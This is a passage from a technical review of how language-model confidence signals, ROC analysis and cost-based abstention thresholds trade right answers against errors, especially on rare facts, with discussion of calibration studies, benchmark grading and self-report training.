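The slope is above 1 throughout because the mixture spreads out the wrong answers. It is steepest at fairly strict thresholds and returns towards 1 at both ends, which gives the zROC a gentle S-shape. A researcher could easily miss the S-shape, because a straight line through eight evenly spaced thresholds, with *H* from 0.99 down to 0.16, has a slope of 1.41 and an R² of 0.996.

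The error has a large effect at strict thresholds. When π is 0.2 and *H* is 0.31, 54% of accepted answers are correct under the mixture, whereas 72% would be correct under a signal with the same AUROC and two normal curves of equal spread.

Cacioli's slopes above 1 for Llama-3-8B-Base would fit a mixture like this, but they would fit a single broad distribution of wrong answers equally well. Mistral's slopes below 1 fit the mixture only if its right answers are also a mixture.

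With real confidence scores, accuracy rises slowly among the most confident answers. Huang and colleagues found that 74.6% of Mistral's answers with a probability of at least 0.95 were right. Keeping only the most confident 70% of those answers raised accuracy to 79.1%. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 82.0%. Neither model's accuracy had clearly reached a ceiling, so these figures do not determine *q*.

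### Whether the share rises with rarity

No study shows that *q* rises with rarity, and the most direct measurement suggests that it falls. Cheang and colleagues divided the people in their Llama questions into three bands by page views. The last two columns below follow from their figures if associated errors have the same signal distribution as right answers.

| Page views | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors | q | Ceiling |
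|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest band | 5% | 1% | 94% | 0.01 | 83% |
| Highest band | 52% | 14% | 34% | 0.29 | 79% |

Base accuracy is much lower for obscure people, but *q* is lower too, and the two changes nearly cancel. The ceiling for the lowest band could be from 75% to 92% because the percentages are rounded.

For obscure people, the larger obstacle is the number of unassociated errors. Suppose a threshold keeps half of the right answers and lets through only 2% of unassociated errors. In the highest band, 77% of the accepted answers would be right. In the lowest band, only 51% would be, because there are so many unassociated errors that even 2% of them equals about three-quarters of the number of right answers accepted. A better error signal could therefore still help with rare facts, but for famous people, answer probability cannot detect much of the remaining error.

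Evidence from Huang and colleagues is less clear. They report that confident errors are most frequent for subjects with between 10 and 10,000 monthly page views, but counting errors above one threshold does not show that the errors' signals match those of right answers. Their results do allow an upper limit on *q*, because *q* cannot exceed *F*/*H* at any threshold. At a probability threshold of 0.95, the limit for five instruction-tuned models is 7% to 16% on PopQA and 5% to 15% on TriviaQA. Each model's limit is slightly higher on PopQA, but a higher limit does not imply a higher *q*. These limits come from one of the tables whose counts conflict.

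The basketball questions suggest how Cheang and colleagues' measurement could miss some errors. A model that knows almost nothing about a player may still name a large city with high confidence, because large cities are probable answers to any birthplace question. Blocking the player's name would hardly change that answer, so the error would count as unassociated even if its signal were as high as that of a right answer. On roughly balanced samples of right and wrong answers, answer probability did work less well for basketball, where the best threshold classified 69% correctly, compared with 82% for films and 81% for songs. To find out whether *q* is higher for such facts, a researcher would have to compare the signal distributions directly within each band of rarity, instead of inferring their overlap from how much an answer depends on the subject's name.

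## Setting an abstention threshold from the ROC

An ROC curve shows every trade-off an error signal offers, but a developer still has to pick one point on it. The best point depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and on the model's base accuracy, which falls as facts get rarer. The curve shows neither, so the same ROC can require very different thresholds for common and rare facts.

### The cost rule

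Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs λ points and declining earns nothing. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it has an expected score of p − λ(1 − p). That is above zero when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the system should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. With λ = 3 it needs a 75% chance of being right, and with λ = 19 it needs 95%.

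Researchers write this rule in several ways. Kalai and colleagues start from a confidence target *t* and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. Their preprint lists a penalty of 2 points for a 75% target, but Moon points out that the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would justify answering at 67% confidence. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, award 1 − t for a right answer and subtract t for a wrong one, which is the same scale divided by 1 + λ. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) states λ in the prompt, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) uses the scores as a training reward.

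If declining earns γ points, the system should answer when p > (λ + γ)/(1 + λ). The main payoffs in *I-CALM* are 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining, so the threshold is 70%, compared with 50% if declining earned nothing. A developer whose users dislike refusals can make γ negative, which lowers the threshold.

### From the rule to a point on the curve

Most error signals are not probabilities, so the developer has to convert the rule into a signal level. Bayes' rule does this. Write π for base accuracy, and LR(x) for the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a signal of *x* occurs among right answers than among wrong ones. Then

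p / (1 − p) = [π / (1 − π)] × LR(x)

The cost rule requires p/(1 − p) to exceed λ, so the system should answer when

LR(x) > λ(1 − π) / π

With λ = 3, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 0.75 if the model gets 80% of the questions right, 3 if it gets 50% right, and 12 if it gets 20% right. At 80% accuracy, the system should answer even when the signal is slightly more typical of a wrong answer.

The likelihood ratio at a threshold equals the slope of the ROC at that point, which is the rate at which the hit rate *H* rises with the false-alarm rate *F*. (This differs from the zROC slope *s*.) The average score per question, πH − λ(1 − π)F, is highest where the ROC slope equals λ(1 − π)/π. For rare facts, that point lies far to the left on the curve, where few correct or incorrect answers pass the threshold.

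A developer who has a set of answers marked right or wrong can find the best threshold without assuming a distribution. Each threshold's score is the number of right answers given minus λ times the number of wrong ones. In the example of 100 answers from the first section, the lenient threshold gave 53 right and 20 wrong, the middle one 45 and 12, and the strict one 28 and 4. With λ = 1, their scores are 33, 33 and 24. With λ = 3, they are −7, 9 and 16, and answering everything would score −60.

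### The same threshold on common and rare facts

With two normal curves of equal spread, the threshold has a simple formula. If *x* is measured in standard deviations from the mean of the wrong answers, ln LR(x) = d′x − d′²/2, so the best threshold is

x = d′/2 + ln[λ(1 − π)/π] / d′

Suppose d′ = 1.3, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.82, and λ = 3. This d′ is realistic for obscure facts. *I-CALM* reports a PopQA test in which a threshold on GPT-5 mini's stated confidence let through 82% of the right answers and 34% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.3.

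| Questions and threshold | x | H | F | Questions answered | Answers that are right | Score per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts (π = 0.8), own threshold | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 71% | 91% | 44.6 |
| Rare facts (π = 0.2), threshold for common facts | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 43% | 38% | −64.0 |
| Rare facts (π = 0.2), own threshold | 2.56 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 2.5% | 83% | 0.8 |

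If the developer uses the threshold for common facts on rare ones, the share of answers that are right drops from 91% to 38%. As in the example of 100 answers, the signal is no worse. The share drops because wrong drafts far outnumber right ones on rare facts, so more wrong drafts than right ones pass the threshold, even though only a third of the wrong drafts pass and four-fifths of the right ones do.

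A stricter threshold restores accuracy to 83% but withholds 90% of the right answers. The system then answers about one rare question in 40 and outscores a system that always declines by less than one point per 100 questions. Both accuracies are above 75% because 75% is the minimum probability of being correct that an answer needs to pass, and most answers that pass exceed it.

At such a strict threshold, small changes in sensitivity greatly change how many questions the system can answer. If d′ on rare facts were 1.0 instead of 1.3, the AUROC would fall only from 0.82 to 0.76, but the system would answer 0.6% of the questions at the best threshold instead of 2.5%. With a d′ of 2.0, it would answer 9%, and 89% of those answers would be right.

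The table assumes that rarity doesn't shift either curve. If rare facts also produce lower signals, a fixed threshold is automatically stricter for them. In this example, both curves would have to move down by 2.1 standard deviations for one threshold to suit both groups. The shift of half a standard deviation in the first section would close less than a quarter of that gap.

### Where stricter thresholds stop helping

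If wrong answers vary more than right ones, so that *s* is above 1, raising the threshold does not always make the remaining answers more reliable. With *x* in wrong-answer standard deviations and μ for the gap between the two means in the same units,

ln LR(x) = ln s + x²/2 − s²(x − μ)²/2

When *s* is 1, the squared terms in *x* cancel and the line rises steadily. When *s* is above 1, the curve bends over, because the wider distribution of wrong answers eventually dominates at the top of the scale as well as at the bottom. The likelihood ratio peaks at x = s²μ/(s² − 1), where

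ln LR = ln s + s²μ² / [2(s² − 1)]

The peak likelihood ratio, LR_max, is the strongest evidence any signal gives in favor of answering. If the ratio required to answer, λ(1 − π)/π, is higher than LR_max, the best policy is to decline every question. This happens when base accuracy π is below λ/(λ + LR_max).

The practical effect depends on where the peak lies. The table compares Cacioli's estimates for Llama-3-8B-Base on TriviaQA with a hypothetical weaker signal. The gap μ equals d_a√[(1 + 1/s²)/2].

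| | d_a = 1.47, s = 1.18 | d_a = 0.7, s = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Gap between means (μ) | 1.36 | 0.62 |
| Highest likelihood ratio | 32 | 2.1 |
| Position of the peak (x) | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| Right answers above the peak | about 2 in 100,000 | 12% |
| Lowest base accuracy at which answering pays, λ = 3 | 9% | 59% |

For the Llama signal, the likelihood ratio peaks so far out in the tail that almost no answer reaches that point, so a developer can treat the ratio as always rising. The peak still limits very strict policies. With a base accuracy of 20% and λ = 19, the required ratio is 76, more than twice the peak value, so no answer would be reliable enough to give.

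The weaker signal reaches its peak among ordinary answers. Suppose again that the model gets 20% of the questions right. With a threshold that keeps 79% of the right answers, 28% of the answers given are right. Tightening the threshold until it keeps 26% of the right answers raises accuracy to 33%, the highest this signal allows. Accuracy then falls to 29% when the threshold keeps 4% of the right answers, and to 23% when it keeps 0.7%. A developer who sees too many errors and keeps tightening the threshold past this point would lose right answers and make the remaining answers less reliable. The mixture of errors in the previous section also limits what a strict threshold can achieve, but there accuracy levels off instead of falling.

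How much the slope matters here depends on λ. With equal spreads and the same d_a of 0.7, the best threshold for λ = 3 would let through fewer than one in 1,000 right answers about rare facts, so the system would abstain on nearly all rare questions anyway. With λ = 1 and the same signal, the system would answer about 2% of the rare questions and get 57% of those right, whereas with the higher-slope signal it should answer none.

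### Slopes below 1

When the signal varies more for right answers than for wrong ones, the likelihood ratio in the Gaussian model rises without limit at high signals, so a stricter threshold always helps. The ratio also rises again at very low signals, where a few right answers lie below nearly all the wrong ones. In theory the system should answer there too. For the values measured for Mistral on TriviaQA (d_a = 1.12, s = 0.78), that region starts about 4.5 standard deviations below the mean of the wrong answers even when base accuracy is 80%, so a developer can ignore it.

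A low slope can matter more than a high AUROC when base accuracy is low. The table applies the best threshold for λ = 3 to three signals, assuming each keeps the same d_a and slope on common and rare facts.

| Signal | AUROC | Common facts: answered | Common facts: right | Rare facts: answered | Rare facts: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d_a = 1.47, s = 1.18 (Llama-3-8B-Base) | 0.85 | 75% | 91% | 1.8% | 80% |
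| d_a = 1.30, s = 1.00 (worked example) | 0.82 | 71% | 91% | 2.5% | 83% |
| d_a = 1.12, s = 0.78 (Mistral-7B-Instruct) | 0.79 | 64% | 91% | 3.8% | 88% |

On common facts, the signals rank in the order of their AUROCs. On rare facts the order reverses, and the model answers twice as many questions with the lowest-AUROC signal as with the highest, while making fewer errors.

The table illustrates the mathematics and does not predict how these models would perform on rare facts. The strictest threshold in Cacioli's July study let through 1 in 8 answers, while the table's thresholds for rare facts let through fewer than 1 in 25. The zROC lines may not stay straight that far out, and nobody has measured either model's slope on rare facts. A developer choosing between two signals for a strict policy should compare their hit rates at the same very low false-alarm rate.

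### How many right answers abstention loses

Measured coverage curves do not require assuming normal distributions. In Cacioli's test, reducing coverage to 50% raised accuracy by 26.3 percentage points for Llama-3-8B-Base, 17.4 for Gemma, and 24.4 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct (from 58.4% to 82.8%). The Instruct model achieved 59% of the gain possible with a perfect signal, slightly more than the base model's 55%.

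Fixing coverage at 50% makes less sense for rare facts. If a model would get only 20 of 100 questions right but has to answer 50 of them, at most 40% of its answers can be right, even with a perfect signal. With the signal in the worked example, 34% would be right.

GPT-5 mini's results on PopQA show a similar problem at 56% coverage. The threshold on stated confidence reduced the share of answers that were wrong from 53%, when the model answered almost everything, to 32%, and kept 82% of the right answers. But the resulting 68% accuracy was still below the 70% that the study's payoffs require. Per 100 questions, 38 right answers, 18 wrong ones and 44 refusals would earn 37.4 points, while declining every question would earn 40. The researchers had chosen the threshold to match the coverage of their prompting method, not to maximise the score.

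In a simulation by Yona and colleagues with an AUROC of 0.71, lowering the error rate from 25% to 5% withholds 52% of the right answers. This error rate is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. Out of 100 questions, the system gives about 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so about 12% of the answers a user sees are still wrong. Lowering that share to 5% would withhold even more right answers.

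Calculating stricter cases from the simulation's distributions shows that reducing errors to 10% of the answers given would discard about 75% of the right answers, and reducing them to 5% would discard about 97%. By Yona and colleagues' own measure, the loss falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches about 0.95. They recommend plotting the whole trade-off between right and wrong answers instead of reporting the AUROC alone.

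### Good AUROC, missed targets

Many developers would rather limit the share of given answers that are wrong than assign a penalty to each error, but the two policies can lead to very different thresholds. In the worked example, a limit of 25% would let the system answer every common question, because only 20% of the drafts are wrong. It would then score 20 points per 100 questions, compared with 44.6 under the penalty rule. The limit applies to the average, so reliable answers can offset unreliable ones, whereas the penalty rule allows an answer only if its expected score is higher than that of abstaining.

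A signal with a good AUROC can also fail to meet an error limit. Phillips and colleagues tested Ministral 8B on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, and it answered 50% correctly. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.81, but it and the other entropy-based signals could bring the error rate below 15% only at very low coverage. When the researchers tuned the threshold to meet a strict error target on one set of questions, the error rate on new questions was well above the target. Combining semantic entropy with a correctness probe lowered the AUROC slightly, to 0.79, but brought error rates closer to their targets.

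Low base accuracy makes the problem worse. Gemma 3 4B got only 17% of the open-ended medical questions in MedicalQA right. For six of the seven signals tested, the reported result at every target from 5% to 30% is the one the study assigns when a system declines every question. One of those signals had an AUROC of 0.79. With equal spreads, that AUROC and base accuracy would let about 3% of questions pass at the 30% target, or about five of the 150 questions used to set the threshold. With so few answers, one or two confident errors can rule out every threshold.

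A threshold can also fail when the questions change. Terven and colleagues rescaled Qwen3-14B's P(True) using 500 marked TriviaQA answers, then applied the same scale and threshold to Natural Questions. They also trained a separate copy of the model to score the answers. At a confidence threshold of 0.65, no more than 35% of the answers should have been wrong.

| Signal | Questions | AUROC | Questions answered | Answers that are wrong |
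|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | TriviaQA | 0.78 | 40% | 23% |
| P(True) | Natural Questions | 0.65 | 21% | 63% |
| Trained scorer | TriviaQA | 0.85 | 41% | 16% |
| Trained scorer | Natural Questions | 0.79 | 15% | 46% |

P(True) became less sensitive on Natural Questions, which explains part of its failure. Low sensitivity does not explain the trained scorer's failure. The scorer ranked answers to Natural Questions about as well as P(True) ranked answers to TriviaQA, where P(True) easily met the limit, yet the scorer missed it by 11 points. The probabilities that Terven and colleagues had fitted on TriviaQA were too high for the harder questions. Under the study's scoring, both systems did worse on Natural Questions than a system that always declines.

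Marking errors exaggerate the failure somewhat. An annotator reviewed 75 sampled Natural Questions responses and found that 19 the automatic scorer had rejected were correct. Applying those corrections reduced the trained scorer's average loss by two-thirds, and the remaining loss was too small to distinguish from zero.

### One threshold or several

The worked example shows the benefit of setting separate thresholds for common and rare facts. Suppose the questions are split evenly between the two groups and λ is 3. A developer who pools the questions finds a base accuracy of 50% and sets a single threshold at *x* = 1.50.

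| | One threshold | A threshold for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Common questions answered | 35% | 71% |
| Answers about common facts that are right | 96% | 91% |
| Rare questions answered | 14% | 2.5% |
| Answers about rare facts that are right | 61% | 83% |
| Right answers per 100 questions | 21.1 | 33.4 |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Score per 100 questions | 11.0 | 22.7 |

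Separate thresholds for common and rare facts give about 12 more right answers per 100 questions than a single threshold, with almost the same number of wrong ones. The single threshold is too strict for common facts and too lenient for rare ones. With it, 86% of answers are right overall, but only 61% are right on rare facts.

The developer could get the same result by converting the signal into a probability separately for each group and applying a single 75% cut-off to all questions. Both methods require the system to estimate how rare a fact is before it answers, for example from page views, and errors in that estimate would put some questions in the wrong group. The groups would be unnecessary if the signal already contained all the relevant information about rarity.

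Some models keep their precision, the share of their output that is correct, steadier across rarity than others. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted Wikidata entities into three popularity bands by the number of statements about them. From the least to the most popular band, GPT-5.4's precision was 76%, 75% and 79%, while its recall, the share of the known facts it produced, rose from 24% to 39%. DeepSeek V3.2's precision was 51% in the two lower bands and 63% in the highest. A stricter threshold on rare facts would produce GPT-5.4's pattern, but the model could also simply know fewer rare facts and attempt proportionally fewer. Distinguishing these explanations would require a draft answer for every fact the model left out.

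### Thresholds with statistical guarantees

A threshold that meets an error limit on past questions may miss it on new ones by chance, especially if a developer has tried many thresholds and kept the best. To reduce this risk, the developer can compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate for each threshold and choose the most lenient threshold whose bound is within the limit. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses this rule with any error signal. In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin use a version of it to check quotations from the Qur'an and Hadith. They measure disagreement among seven model outputs and adjust the bound for the number of thresholds tried. Their system reached 94% accuracy after abstaining on 44% of the passages.

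To show with 95% confidence that no more than 10% of answers are wrong, a developer needs at least 29 marked answers above the threshold, even if all of them are right, because 0.9²⁹ is just below 0.05. In the worked example, the best threshold for rare facts has a true error rate of 17% among the answers given. With 15 wrong answers out of 90, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is just under 25%. But only 2.5% of questions about rare facts pass that threshold, so collecting 90 answers would take about 3,600 marked questions.

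Guarantees can sharply reduce coverage. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared a threshold tuned to a 20% error limit with one that carries a guarantee. They used the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as the signal on TriviaQA and repeated the test on 100 random splits.

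| Model | Tuned threshold: answered | Tuned threshold: wrong | Guaranteed threshold: answered | Guaranteed threshold: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.7% | 19.9% | 0.4% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8% | 20.2% | 39.0% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.0% | 20.2% | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 9.1% |

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the guaranteed thresholds let the same models answer 61% to 78% of the questions. The difference is probably due to base accuracy, because on CommonsenseQA the models could answer nearly everything with an error rate of about 20%. Weaker signals do not explain it, since the AUROC ranges on the two tests were almost identical. The method needs a safety margin equal to coverage multiplied by the distance between the error rate and the limit, so when coverage is low, the margin is small however accurate the answers are.

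The same arithmetic makes small statistical errors more serious on rare facts. If a method's allowance for chance is too small by 0.001 per question asked, the error rate among given answers can exceed the limit by 0.1 percentage points at full coverage and by 4 points at 2.5% coverage. Wang and colleagues constructed an example in which the tuned threshold has an average error rate of 20.8% against a limit of 20%. On the real question sets, the tuned thresholds' error rates were also close to the limit. Part of the lost coverage is specific to their method, since an older approach, Learn then Test, answered more questions in 51 of 60 comparisons, though it offers a somewhat different guarantee.

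Even a valid guarantee limits only the average error rate across answers. On CommonsenseQA, one guaranteed threshold allowed about 10 more answers per 100 questions than a stricter threshold did, and 23% of those additional answers were wrong. The overall error rate stayed within the 20% limit because the other answers were wrong less often.

A guarantee over all questions also provides little assurance about the rare ones. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a 10% error limit on multiple-choice science questions, using a 95% confidence bound. When they changed the mix of easy and hard questions, the error rate under a single threshold exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials.

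They then gave each difficulty group its own threshold and adjusted the bounds so that all of them should hold at the same time. With the original mix of questions, the group thresholds stayed within the limit in all 500 trials for two of the three models, whereas the single threshold had exceeded it in 9% to 11% of trials. Coverage fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen3-4B and from 70% to 48% for Llama-3.1-8B. The group thresholds were also more cautious than necessary, since only about 2% of the answers were wrong under a 10% limit.

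Salem and colleagues tested group thresholds in general more than they tested thresholds for rarity. They formed the difficulty groups from the same confidence score that the thresholds use, so the "hard" group consists of answers with weak signals. A group defined by rarity would contain answers with both weak and strong signals, and its base accuracy would matter more.

For rare facts, a developer can either collect thousands of marked questions to justify a few answers or decline every question. With the signal in the worked example, declining every rare question would lose less than one point per 100 questions, so a guarantee would be worth the effort only with a better signal or a smaller penalty for errors.

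## Whether models act on their own error signals

When a developer applies an external threshold to the error signal, the system always follows the signal, because the program compares two numbers. In an ordinary chatbot, the model writes either an answer or "I don't know". Those refusals protect users only if they occur mainly on questions where the signal is low.

### An experiment in four phases

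The most direct test is in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), by the group that had Gemma check its own TriviaQA answers. It tests four models on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, each rewritten as a choice between four options. One question is who won the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, with the options Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and "Golden Gate". The models were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 80 billion. The analysis leaves out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained so rarely (4%).

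| Phase | What the researchers did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offered four options and no way to abstain | GPT-4o got 63.7% right |
| 2 | Added a fifth option, to abstain | GPT-4o abstained on 56.6%, and 69.1% of its answers were right |
| 3 | Altered Gemma's hidden states to raise or lower confidence | Abstention ranged from 7.0% to 66.5% |
| 4 | Told the models to abstain below a stated confidence | Abstention rose with the stated threshold |

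The error signal was the probability the model gave to its chosen answer in phase 1, rescaled to be well calibrated. Models could not yet abstain in that phase, so the option to abstain cannot have influenced the signal.

In phase 2, a rise of 10 percentage points in GPT-4o's confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence had roughly ten times as large an effect as question difficulty, how well retrieved text matched the question, or any feature of the question's wording. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, but the shift from abstaining to answering was gradual. The fitted curve implies that it would abstain about a quarter of the time even at 100% confidence.

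GPT-4o's refusals used only a small part of the information in its confidence signal, for which Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90. If confidence were normally distributed with equal spread for right and wrong answers, answering only the 43% of questions with the highest confidence would have given about 94% accuracy. GPT-4o answered the same share of questions and got 69% right. The prompt may explain some of the gap. It included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, so some refusals may have meant "none of these" instead of "I'm not sure".

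Phase 3 tested causation by activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's hidden state while it runs. To find that list, the researchers took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly and compared the 25 on which it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with the 25 on which it barely did. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of 500 other questions. Adding the difference between the two groups cut abstention to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%.

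This is strong evidence that something in the hidden state controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it is confidence in being right, because the researchers chose the 50 questions partly by how probable abstaining was. They attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift of probability from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But Gemma always picked its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the abstention option was more probable than each of the other four. The measure of shifted probability is the change in the abstention option's margin over the others, so it would account for much of the effect whatever the added numbers represented.

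Steering also improved accuracy only slightly. Gemma got 53.7% of its answers right when it answered 93% of the questions, and 59.2% right when it answered only a third of them. Its confidence had an AUROC of only 0.62, so its accuracy would not have improved much even if it had followed this signal perfectly.

In phase 4, the stated threshold ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. GPT-4o responded to it, but too cautiously. When its confidence was 80%, it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of 46%. With the wording used for the other models, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain most often at a threshold of 100%. Moon's smaller models also reacted strongly to wording, but they barely reacted to the stated threshold.

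Verbal ratings also predicted abstention in all four models, even after the analysis controlled for the probability-based signal. But the ratings were worse than that signal at separating right answers from wrong ones, so some of a model's refusals seem to depend on the less reliable of the two.

The study did not sort questions by rarity, and its multiple-choice format makes it uncertain whether the results apply to rare facts. In Gemma, the hidden state at the end of the question, before the options, contained almost no information about later confidence. The signal appeared only after the model had read the options, which closed-book questions don't have.

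### Right, wrong and declined on obscure facts

Plain accuracy scores both refusals and wrong answers as zero. The Omniscience Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, amounts to the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so it runs from −100 to 100 and refusals count as zero. Under the cost rule, this is a penalty of one point per error, which favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%.

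On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 leads on accuracy with 68%, and Gemini 4 Carbon is not among the top three entries, the lowest of which has 66%.

Together, the two scores show roughly how each model balances answering against declining. Fable 5.1 must have got about 22% of the questions wrong and declined about 10%. The scores give only ranges for Gemini 4 Carbon's error and refusal rates. The table also includes OpenAI's two older models on SimpleQA, a different test, and shows how a penalty of three points per error would change the scores.

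| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |
| Omniscience | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |
| Omniscience | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54–66% | 0–12% | 22–46% | 54 | 30–54 |

When Fable 5.1 did not get a question right, it gave a wrong answer about 69% of the time, compared with at most 35% for Gemini 4 Carbon. A user who can easily check answers might prefer Fable 5.1, but if a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, Fable 5.1 is barely better than a system that never answers.

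We can't tell from these scores whether Gemini 4 Carbon has a better error signal than Fable 5.1 or only a stricter threshold for answering. That depends on how many of the questions Fable 5.1 refused it could have answered correctly. If it would have got 2 of every 10 right, then, assuming two normal curves of equal spread, the best threshold on its own signal would raise its index only from 46 to about 48. If it would have got almost none right, its signal must be much better than in the first case, and a stricter threshold could raise its index to about 56, above Gemini's.

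An earlier comparison by Yona and colleagues had the same ambiguity. They plotted 2025 results from SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. Most leading models answered nearly every question and made many errors. The few that made fewer errors also gave fewer right answers, and no model came close to combining few errors with many right answers. Yona and colleagues took this as a sign that models cannot tell their errors from their knowledge. It also partly reflects how much the models know, since a model can achieve both only if it knows most of the answers.

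### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame guessing on tests that give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, so a guess can only raise a model's score. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, on which admitting ignorance may still score below a fair answer that contains a false statement.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that adding another hallucination test would probably do little while developers compete on the other nine benchmarks. It proposes changing the established benchmarks so that each question states a confidence target and the matching penalty for a mistake, such as 90% and nine points. Some exams have had similar rules, including India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT.

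Stating the penalty for wrong answers makes the comparison between models fairer. If the penalty is hidden, a model's score depends partly on whether its criterion for answering happens to suit the grader. Stating the penalty lets the model adjust its criterion, so a single model could be the best at every target. A grader can also ask the same questions at several targets and check whether refusals rise and errors fall as the target increases.

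The argument is about incentives, and no training experiment has yet isolated the effect of leaderboard scoring on guessing. A stated penalty also will not help if the model does not respond to it. GPT-4o partly adjusted to a stated threshold in Kumaran's fourth phase, but GPT-5 mini made about as many errors in *I-CALM* with a 100-point penalty as with a 1-point penalty. GPT-5 shifted its criterion a great deal in the sorting tasks with stated risks.

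For rare facts, penalizing wrong answers would mainly make a model's criterion for answering stricter, because the penalty carries no information about which obscure birthplaces the model has wrong. The penalty may be more useful as an incentive for developers to improve the model's error signal. A better signal can't raise the score under plain accuracy, where the best policy is never to decline, but it can when wrong answers are penalized.

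Some rankings have started to count errors. The general index that Artificial Analysis (2026) released in October gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on the Omniscience questions and 5% to avoiding hallucinations. Twelve days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a score for models that specialise in making decisions. A right answer earns more than 50 points out of 100 and a wrong one less than 50, with the exact score depending on the model's confidence. The company also added an option to decline to its multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine benchmarks that had given no credit for "I don't know". It words that option in ten different ways, which is sensible because wording has a large effect on abstention.

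### Training on self-reports

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* trains models with pairs of questions, one asking for a fact and the other asking whether the model knows it. The method, ESMA, makes many copies of a model and adds small random changes to each copy's parameters. A copy scores two points for a right answer with a "yes" to the second question, zero for a wrong answer with a "yes", and one whenever it says "no". ESMA then moves the original model's parameters towards the changes that scored best. A copy gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose and then saying "no", because that scores one point and a right answer scores at least one with either reply.

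Training on TriviaQA raised the type 2 d′ of five small models from 0.04–0.64 to 0.89–1.02. GPT-5.2 scored 0.94, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.95 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.68 without this training. Gemini 3 Flash's self-reports matched its results on 91% of questions, the highest rate, but mostly because it was usually right and its self-report was "yes" 96% of the time.

The training also affected which questions models declined to answer. A prompt told them to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer, an instruction never used in training. The match between answering and being right rose from 60% to 78% for the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, by 12 percentage points for the 1.5-billion-parameter version, and by 7 points for the 7-billion-parameter version.

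The test closest to rare knowledge used invented facts, which no model could have seen in earlier training. The researchers taught Qwen2.5 1.5B half of the question-and-answer pairs in FictionalQA, a dataset about fictional events, and then ran ESMA on TriviaQA alone. On the fictional facts, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65 while accuracy stayed at about 51%. The researchers conclude that the model was drawing on its own knowledge, because it had not been trained to judge questions about these events.

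Other figures in the same table make this result less convincing. The share of questions on which the self-report was accurate fell from 53.9% to 49.0%. The model got 48.9% of the questions wrong, so saying "no" every time would have been accurate almost as often. If all the figures come from the same replies, a d′ of 0.65 is possible only if the model said "yes" to fewer than 1 in 500 of the questions it got right. With a criterion that strict, the d′ would depend on a handful of replies. An AUROC for the probability of "yes" on these questions would show whether the signal improved.

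A second difficulty is that the test seems to have mixed taught and untaught questions, since accuracy was about 50% after training on half the pairs. A model could then tell right from wrong answers by recognising which questions it had seen. With real rare facts, recognising the subject is often not enough to tell whether an answer is right.

### What trained confidence tracks

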